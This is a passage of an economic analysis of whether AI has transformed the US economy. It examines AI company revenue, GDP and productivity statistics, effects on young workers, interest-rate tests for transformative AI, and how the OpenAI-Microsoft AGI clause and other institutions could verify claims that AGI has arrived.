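Revenue can be much smaller than the benefit to customers. If an accounting firm pays $20,000 for a system that saves it $100,000 of staff time, the AI company records $20,000 in revenue and the firm or its clients keep the other $80,000. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to subscription revenue, however much it helps them. Price cuts widen the gap. If a developer halves its price and customers then use 60% more, revenue falls by 20%.

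When customers pay by the amount of text, revenue also depends on an answer's length rather than its importance. A short answer that prevents a dangerous prescription, for example, would bring in very little. Anthropic found that conversations matching pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text as those matching statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists' pay is nearly three times as high.

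The revenue figures still give a rough idea of how large the hidden benefit would have to be. Anthropic's third-quarter pace and OpenAI's September run rate add up to about $118 billion a year. For customers' total benefit to equal a tenth of US GDP, or $3 trillion, they would have to gain about $25 for every dollar they paid. Including other developers' sales would lower that ratio, while excluding the many customers outside the United States would raise it. A return that high is possible on some tasks, such as finding a serious fault in a company's accounts, but an average that high across all paid use would be hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that most respondents see no effect on earnings.

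Revenue can also exceed the benefit, because customers pay for experiments that fail. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some sales also stay within the AI industry. If a start-up charges programmers $100 for a coding tool and pays Anthropic $60 for the model inside it, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, although the programmers spent only $100. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models. On nine months' revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

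Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than first purchases. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Few companies would increase their spending that much after a failed trial, so most of these customers presumably think Claude is worth the money, though they could be mistaken.

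## National statistics and financial markets

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That was the fastest growth in three years, and AI contributed to it. But a building boom alone can raise GDP, so GDP growth can't show whether AI is transforming the economy. Output per hour and employment are better evidence of what AI has changed so far, and interest rates give some idea of what investors expect it to change later.

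### Building AI and using it

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), examines the construction of AI infrastructure separately from the use of AI at work. A data centre adds to spending as soon as a company pays for it, and it pushes up the price of chips and other inputs. AI tools instead affect the economy by letting people produce more in an hour or by changing which workers a firm needs.

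The effects of construction are easy to see. Investment in data centres and their equipment has risen sharply, and memory chips have become more expensive. Software prices have also risen, possibly in part because software now includes AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that these price rises have raised headline inflation.

The effects of using AI are much fainter. AI seems to be affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but its overall effects on employment look small and mixed, and its effect on productivity also looks small. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly before generative AI had spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would keep the national effect small even if the heaviest users gained a lot.

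The timing is good evidence that something other than generative AI started the pickup, but weaker evidence about what has sustained it. If the pandemic raised productivity growth by half a point and AI's contribution grew to replace that boost as it faded, the growth rate would look the same throughout.

Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before Astra's release. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity because, like earlier general-purpose technologies, it spreads widely, prompts further inventions and keeps improving. They keep this forecast separate from what they measured.

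### Why imported servers matter

The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that such calculations don't deduct imported equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

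Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, conclude for this reason that the boom adds less to GDP than headlines suggest. It also makes GDP a poor guide to how much companies are spending on AI, as Axios notes in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the third quarter, business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, while imports of all kinds took 2.58 percentage points off GDP growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). If companies stopped buying servers, imports would fall too, so GDP would fall by less than investment.

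The national accounts have no category for AI, so its net contribution to growth has to be estimated. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. It finds a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the size varied considerably from quarter to quarter. The estimate depends on which categories are included, and researchers at the St. Louis Fed also count research and development, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). Companies' own investment totals don't isolate AI spending either, since servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

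AI probably also lifted third-quarter growth through consumer spending, which rose at a 4.2% rate, mostly thanks to richer households whose wealth had grown with the stock market. Investors' hopes for AI can therefore raise GDP this year even if AI itself produces nothing.

### Why output per hour has risen

The Tribune reports that labour productivity rose 3.6% in the third quarter because output grew 3.7% while hours worked grew only 0.1%, all at annual rates. Manufacturing productivity rose just 0.3%. BLS published these figures three weeks before BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, so the next productivity estimate will probably be higher.

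In that revision, BEA raised its estimate of investment mainly because BLS had revised its figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If businesses spend 10% more on software and its price has risen by 6%, they have bought about 4% more software. When statisticians later revise the price increase down to 2%, the estimated increase in software bought rises to about 8%. Measured output and productivity also rise, even though no one's work has changed.

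Output per hour can also rise without better technology, for example when the mix of workers changes. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten farm workers each produce $40, an average of $94. If tighter immigration policy removes the ten farm workers, the average rises to $100, a gain of more than 6%, though none of the remaining workers produces more. Mint gives this as one reason why US output grew faster than employment in 2025, along with a sharp fall in temporary jobs. A gap of that size is not rare, since output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

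Firms can also raise measured productivity by using what they already have more fully, as when a delivery company fills vans that used to run half empty. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which removes this effect, grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Luck also calculates that slower growth in labour input could account for the whole measured pickup in TFP. His figures stop before the strong third quarter, and adjustments for how hard people and machines work are estimates. Even so, his findings seriously weaken the argument that the recent productivity figures prove an AI boom.

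If AI is driving the pickup in U.S. productivity growth, the industries that use it most should account for much of the increase. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries with higher AI adoption. But they also find that adoption explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to national productivity growth, and that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains.

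Soto and colleagues compare sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in information, finance and professional services than in construction or hospitality, but these trends have been fairly steady over time. If a sector's productivity grew by 3% a year before ChatGPT and still grows by 3%, its lead over construction is not evidence of an AI effect, though a widening lead would be better evidence.

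### Young workers in exposed jobs

The national labour market shows little sign of mass displacement. New claims for unemployment benefit are at a 57-year low, Khaleej Times reports, and employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September. But benefit claims mostly record people who have lost jobs, so they usually don't include graduates who can't find a first job.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen began their "Canaries" study in 2025, using payroll records from ADP. In their August 2026 update, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the economists don't claim that AI is destroying jobs in general.

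The original study ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. It then compared the change in young workers' employment in more exposed occupations with the change in less exposed occupations at the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of a company cutting all hiring because its sales have collapsed. It doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hits exposed occupations for reasons other than AI, such as a slump in demand for programmers after the pandemic hiring spree.

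A gap of about 19% can also arise when workers change occupations, even if none of them become unemployed. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in comparison jobs. If ten of them move from customer service to nursing, 90 remain in exposed jobs and 110 are in the others, which is a gap of 18% (90/110 = 0.82), though all 200 still have work. The move may be bad for those ten, but an economist can't tell from the gap alone how many people ended up unemployed.

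Remote work could also explain the decline in junior hiring. Work that a language model can help with is usually done on a computer, and people can do much of it from home. Since the pandemic, employers may have decided that it is too hard to train juniors they seldom meet, or that a remote job could go to someone in a lower-wage country. Either decision would reduce junior hiring in the same occupations that AI would affect. In the original study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors excluded occupations suited to remote work and still found a decline. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a measure of whether a job *can* be remote doesn't show how employers changed their training or hiring.

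Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. They used job advertisements to identify firms recruiting people to bring in generative AI, then compared junior and senior employment at those firms with employment at firms that placed no such advertisements. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms, and Soto and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the effect came through slower hiring rather than layoffs. But the adopting firms may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have hired too many juniors in 2021.

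Industry-level evidence points the other way. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, though the result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Both findings could be true, since a bank might hire fewer graduate analysts but more young people for its branches. In the Danish study described earlier, employment of young staff fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, but those records end in 2024.

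Brookings, the Washington think tank, reviewed recent research and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. The Canaries gap is probably real, since payroll records cover so many people, but its cause is less certain. Even if AI caused all of it, the national effect would be hard to see. If 3% of all workers were young people in exposed jobs and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by 0.6%.

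### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of a much larger change, an economic singularity, after which growth keeps accelerating because ever cheaper computing takes over a growing share of production. Whether that can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs, which also determines how much bottleneck tasks limit growth.

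If the economy can readily replace labour and other inputs with computing, several things should happen well before growth explodes. Productivity growth should speed up. Capital should grow faster than output and take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up more of that capital. People should also spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper. If that share falls instead, people are not switching to information fast enough for it to dominate the economy.

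Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity around the end of this century or later. His data predate generative AI, but newer figures exist for some of the same indicators.

| Expected sign | Recent US reading | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
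| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in 2007–19 and 2.1% since 1947 | Only a return to the long-run average |
| Capital takes more of national income | Labour share of 53.0%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | 2.7% against 2.6% in 2025 | Barely |
| Information technology makes up more of capital | Rapid investment in computers and data centres | Probably |
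| Spending shifts towards information as it gets cheaper | Prices of memory chips and software have risen | Not clearly |

AI can't explain much of the fall in the labour share, even though that fall looks like the strongest sign of transformative AI. The share began to fall long before ChatGPT, and people still do only a tiny part of US work with AI. Figures for single quarters are also unreliable. In September, BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a record low, yet in November BLS called the third quarter's higher figure of 53.0% the lowest ever, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upward.

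The investment boom makes the other signs harder to interpret, because companies that expect a transformation will buy computers whether or not they are right. Expectations alone would be less likely to speed up productivity growth, which has so far only returned to its average.

### What the accounts miss

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes this remark beside a recent prediction about AI. One possible reply, then and now, is that the benefits exist but the national accounts don't count them.

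GDP mostly misses the value of free services, so they are the most obvious way an AI boom could go unmeasured. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from the internet and online shopping. The gains from free AI would still have to be very large to hide a boom. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or roughly $1,100 per adult. To add a hidden percentage point to growth every year, the value of free AI would have to rise by about $1,100 per adult every year.

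Changes in quality and price are harder to rule out. Statisticians estimate the output of many services from firms' revenue, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the estimate. If AI lets an accounting firm cut its fee for a tax return from $400 to $300 and the firm prepares the same number of returns, its revenue falls by 25%. If the official price index doesn't capture the cut, measured output also falls by 25%, even though clients received the same service as before.

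An error like this affects the national total less when the customer is another business. If the accounting firm's client is a bakery, the bakery's costs fall and the national accounts still measure bread output correctly, but the gain would appear in the statistics as the bakery's instead of the accounting firm's.

The *productivity J-curve*, an idea of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, describes how uncounted investment distorts measured productivity. National accounts record a server as an asset when a firm buys it. If staff spend a month rewriting procedures and learning to check AI output, the new procedures are also an asset, but statisticians count few assets of this kind. The accounts therefore show a month of work with little output, and measured productivity dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

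The figures below are for a hypothetical firm that always employs people for 100 hours. It spends some of those hours on reorganisation, and each hour spent this way creates an asset worth one unit of output.

| Year | Hours on client work | Output per client hour | Measured output | Value of new procedures | Output including procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
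| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.10 | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| 3 | 98 | 1.20 | 117.6 | 2 | 119.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.25 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 10%, although the staff produce as much as before if the new procedures are counted as output. In year 3, measured productivity rises by 19%, while output including procedures grows by less than 10%. Official figures therefore understate progress during the reorganisation and overstate it afterwards. A surge in measured productivity could be partly the delayed result of earlier spending, and might not last.

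Economists disagreed in early 2026 about whether the upswing had already begun, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. The question is hard to settle with data because nobody measures how many hours US firms spend on reorganisation.

### When these explanations would stop being credible

The J-curve can keep a boom out of the statistics only while uncounted investment keeps growing. A firm that devotes 10% of its hours to reorganisation every year has a lower level of measured output, but its measured growth is normal. Suppose output grew by 5% a year and the statistics recorded 2%. Uncounted investment would have to reach about 3% of measured GDP after one year and 16% after five, which is at least as much as US businesses now invest in buildings, equipment and software combined. The J-curve could therefore hide a few tenths of a point of growth for several years, but not plausibly a tripling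 of the growth rate for a decade.

Slow adoption can last much longer than that. Growiec and colleagues give it, together with the J-curve, as a likely reason for AI's disappointing economic effects so far. People who say that GDP misses free services and new procedures are claiming that the transformation is happening unseen. But slow adoption can't be used to defend the claim that AI has *already* transformed the economy, because saying that firms need more time concedes that the transformation hasn't happened yet.

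Computers are a rough precedent for how long to wait for productivity gains. Smith notes that by 1998, eleven years after Solow's remark, the US was well into an IT-driven productivity boom. Eleven years from ChatGPT's launch is 2033. But it would be unreasonable to wait that long to examine the earliest adopters, such as software companies, which have used coding agents heavily since 2025. If most of them have stopped reorganising by 2030 and their output per hour still grows no faster than it did in 2019, the claim that gains are still to come will be hard to believe for those companies and less convincing for everyone else.

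### What interest rates should do before a boom

Financial markets can react to growth that hasn't arrived. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. The *real* interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should therefore rise when people expect rapid growth. Economists write this as the Ramsey relation:

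***r* = *ρ* + *γg***

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *ρ* measures how much people prefer having something now to having it later. *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. If *γ* is 2, the same two growth rates give 5% and 21%.

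Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this relation as a test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real rates whether they thought it would make people rich or kill them, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or may not be alive in 20 years. They compared countries' real rates with growth forecasts and found that long-term rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded that real rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI soon. In 2025 a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond paid about 2.5% a year, close to what ordinary growth would imply.

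Low rates show that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but investors may still have given it some chance. Suppose they are certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and consider two possibilities for the 20 years after that, 2% or 10%. With the same *ρ* of 1% and *γ* of 1, a bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years is worth $40.66 today if growth stays at 2%, and $8.21 if it jumps to 10%. The bond's price today is roughly the average of these two values, weighted by the probability investors give each growth rate.

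| Chance of 10% growth after ten years | Price of the bond | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37.41 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $24.43 | 4.7% |
| 100% | $8.21 | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive economic growth adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the rate, an increase that the effects of ordinary news could easily hide. The test can reject the idea that markets treat explosive growth as near certain, but it can't distinguish a 10% chance from no chance.

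Share prices would be a worse test, because faster growth raises expected dividends, which pushes prices up, but also raises interest rates, which pushes them down. A share that pays a $3 dividend growing by 2% a year is worth $100 to investors who require a 5% return, since 3 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 100. If expected growth rises by eight percentage points, interest rates may rise by the same amount, leaving the share worth $100. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026 amid doubts about AI's funding, profitability and regulation. Those doubts are mostly about which companies will make money, so the fall is weak evidence of how fast the economy will grow.

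### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks, across ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds. Yields should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that a boom was closer.

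In terms of the Ramsey relation, investors came either to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi can't fully separate these explanations. Yields would fall if a model made investors less worried about human extinction, and also if it made them think an age of abundance was further away.

The result also depends on what investors expected before the release. If they had given a new model a 30% chance of being able to replace most office workers, and it turned out to be only a good assistant, yields could fall even though AI had improved. Only a handful of major releases occurred in those two years, and other economic news arrived in the weeks after each one. The study covers models far weaker than Astra, so it can't show how investors responded to the announcements of September 2026.

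Interest rates move for many reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve's main rate was in a range of 3.75% to 4.00%, and markets expected it to rise because inflation had reached 3.8%. After subtracting inflation, the short-term real rate was about zero, which reflected the central bank's policy rather than a belief that growth had ended. Long-term bond yields are less sensitive to such decisions, but they still respond to government borrowing and investors' demand for safe assets. Technology companies that borrow heavily to build data centres may also push rates up before AI has raised incomes.

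The relation also assumes that everyone shares equally in growth. If most of the gains went to a few shareholders, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would hold interest rates down during a boom.

Markets can also be wrong. An investor convinced that growth will explode could bet against long-term bonds, but their price might take ten years to collapse, and a temporary fall in rates could bankrupt the investor first. The profit would also come when money was least useful, because either almost everyone would be rich or humanity would be extinct. Few professional investors would want to hold such a bet, so even those who think the market is wrong may do little to correct it.

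## Who could verify the claim

Investors can bet on explosive growth, but nobody has asked them to decide whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that someone would have to decide this, and for almost seven years some of their obligations to each other depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. They changed the test repeatedly before dropping it.

### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. The blog post *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was in its Charter, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had met that definition,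 according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI stood to gain from making that declaration, and outsiders had nothing to check it against.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the Charter's definition, not a replacement. The profit requirement favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

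Auditors can check a company's past profits, but the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, which is a forecast. A system that earned $5 billion a year in profit would need 20 years to reach a total of $100 billion at that rate, or five if its profits doubled every year. The two companies could have agreed on every figure in the accounts but disagreed about whether the system was AGI because their forecasts differed.

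On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The new terms, summarized in OpenAI (2025), also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts that share at about 20%, which would be about $10 billion a year at OpenAI's September 2026 run rate of almost $50 billion.

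The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but under the published terms it had no role until OpenAI made a declaration. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that the companies didn't publish the panel's members or criteria. Altman and Nadella didn't share a definition or a timeline either, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. This doesn't prove that the panel would have been biased, but the public would have had to trust its verdict without knowing who reached it or how.

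On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Because they had never published the definition, outsiders still couldn't tell whether the profit threshold applied.

Two months later they changed the terms again. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract supports their reading.

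There is no public sign that the panel ever met. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but OpenAI made no formal declaration for a panel to verify. The published terms of April 2026 don't mention the panel, so it may still formally exist.

| Terms | What had to happen | Who decided | What an outsider could check | Whom the terms favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
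| 2019 | OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Apparently still OpenAI | Past profits, but not the forecast | Microsoft and other early investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel agrees | The panel | The dates, but not the grounds for a verdict | Mostly Microsoft, which kept its model rights after AGI |
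| April 2026 | Nothing related to AGI | Nobody | The dates | Both: AGI can't end Microsoft's payments, and OpenAI's total has a cap |

Other industries have found better triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Drug companies tie payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. These triggers can miss real losses, though, because a storm can flatten a town without reaching the agreed wind speed at the weather station.

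Microsoft and OpenAI eventually settled on calendar dates as the trigger. OpenAI said it made the change for simplicity and predictability, which the companies may have wanted whatever they thought of the AGI test, so the change doesn't prove that a workable test is impossible. But when Brockman announced the AGI era four months later, neither company had a known contractual reason to check his claim. Amazon might have one, since its investment in OpenAI could reportedly depend on whether OpenAI lists its shares or achieves AGI.

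### A framework for judging definitions

Anyone ruling on a claim of AGI needs a definition that can support a ruling. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria. A definition is *operationalisable* if competent people could agree on the outcome of a test. It has *generality* if it requires breadth across domains and the claimant can't pick the tasks afterwards. It is *explicit on autonomy* if it says whether a system must act on its own, and it has a *reference standard* if it names what the system is compared with, such as a group of people. It has *procedural stability* if the same rule gives comparable results over time and nobody can change it after seeing a score.

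There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise it. An interest in the outcome affects whether a definition should serve as a public standard, though it doesn't make the definition wrong. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it, and the Charter names no certifier and offers no appeal. OpenAI can also benefit from either answer, since claiming AGI can help it raise money and denying AGI can keep regulators away.

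Aguilera Briones then tests the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is tested against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition scored | Operationalisable | General | Explicit on autonomy | Reference standard | Stable | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
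| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the judge accepts the choice of tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Hendrycks's ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

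The claim holds only under the definition with the lowest scores. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because letting the claimant choose the tasks makes a definition hard to judge claims by and easy to satisfy.

A supporter of the claim could reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, because failing at unfamiliar puzzles may not matter much in a system that can do most of an educated person's job. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force but considers it an argument about which definition to use, and thinks its supporters should make that argument openly.

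The scores deserve limited weight because one person chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and the claim under test, and gave every score. According to the paper, nobody has checked whether other scorers would agree. The evidence is also old. It includes the 2025 competition's best score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 24%, and Astra has since scored 62.7% on that test's successor with the Standard harness. Repeating the assessment with the systems of autumn 2026 could change the verdicts in the last column.

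### Courts

In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. He dropped the suit a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

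A later suit, over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, did reach trial. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026). The jury didn't rule on the merits of his complaint or on AGI. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that any appeal will focus on a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

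Unlike researchers, courts can order a company to hand over internal test results and can question its engineers under oath. But they can do so only in a dispute brought by someone with a legal stake. In a contract case, the judge would also interpret "AGI" as the two companies meant it, even if others define it differently. If the contract contained a profit threshold, the ruling could depend mostly on a revenue forecast.

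### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public has to be more careful in its prospectus than at a press briefing. Under US law, investors can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the prospectus without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews whether the prospectus gives investors the information they need, but it doesn't certify that the product works or will change the economy.

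In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Claude as having "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Somebody could check this claim about adoption after settling what counts as an enterprise, as adoption and as a single technology. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a passage about the economy, in which Anthropic writes that AI's "incredible economic value" may bring more disruption than earlier technologies did. An investor would struggle to prove this second claim false, because Anthropic writes only that the disruption may happen.

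Prospectuses also contain more information about dangers to the company than about changes outside it. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. This second prospectus would help verify the claim only if somebody were liable for errors in it.

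OpenAI is preparing to sell shares too. If the company states in its prospectus that AGI has arrived, investors will be able to hold it to that claim in court. Leaving the claim out won't prove that Astra falls short, because a careful lawyer might delete the term just for being vague.

### Statistical agencies and outside auditors

Government statisticians are best placed to measure economic effects, but they know almost nothing about the systems that may have caused them. They can find that accounting firms produce more per hour, but their standard surveys can't show whether Astra, better office software or a simpler tax code is responsible. Developers can see how their systems are used but not the results. An agency could link the two kinds of record, much as Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers to Danish tax data. It would need strict privacy rules and either the developers' cooperation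 or a law requiring it.

Outside auditors could see more of what happens inside AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both are about safety, so an auditor could confirm that a company has tested a model for help with biological weapons without examining whether accountants get more done with it.

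Auditors inside a lab could still settle some economic claims if they were authorized to check them. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators, and thezvi also finds this promise in the prospectus. Those evaluators could sample the work behind Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and have people rather than Claude rate it. The result would cover only one company, but outsiders can't currently check even that.

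For now, developers mostly certify themselves. Aguilera Briones compares their safety frameworks and finds that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its framework. Anthropic also decides for itself, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent review.

### Whether a contested term can have a verdict

More access might not help if the dispute is about what the word means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie identified concepts, such as "art" and "democracy", that competent speakers will always dispute because applying them is partly a way of praising something. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" shares several features of these concepts. Another test result won't settle a disagreement about which abilities matter. On this view, the dispute over Astra is partly about values, and an expert panel could only add its own values to it.

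The opposing view is that people often verify claims made with contested words, such as "poverty", once they have agreed on terms. Statisticians can count the households below a stated income without everyone agreeing that the line captures everything important about being poor. Similarly, a judge could rule on whether Astra beats the median accountant at 1,000 specified tasks without an opinion on the nature of intelligence.

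The sceptics are right about the sentence "AGI has arrived", but they haven't shown that a more specific sentence would have the same problem. Whoever chooses the specific terms can strongly influence the verdict, which is a reason to fix them in public before the test. OpenAI plans to do the reverse with another milestone. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point.

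### What a checkable claim must state

A supporter and a critic of Huang's statement could accept every published test result and still disagree about which *system* he meant and the *date* by which it qualified. They could also disagree about the *tasks* it has to do, which *people* it has to beat, how much *supervision* it may have and what it may *cost*. To settle the claim, they would also need a *threshold* for success, *access to the data* and a *judge* they both trust. A claim that states all nine leaves much less to argue about.

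The table rewrites the September claim in this form, using the Charter's definition because OpenAI has published no other that is as detailed.

| Term | What the September statements left open | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| System | "This model, the last one, or the next one" | GPT-6 Astra as sold at its release, with the tools that ChatGPT gives it |
| Date | About now | 3 September 2026 |
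| Tasks | "Economically valuable work" | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from all paid US work, in proportion to 2025 wages |
| Human comparison | "Humans" | The median person who does the task for a living |
| Supervision | "Highly autonomous" | Astra can ask the client questions, but nobody corrects its work |
| Cost | No limit | No more than the worker's pay for the task |
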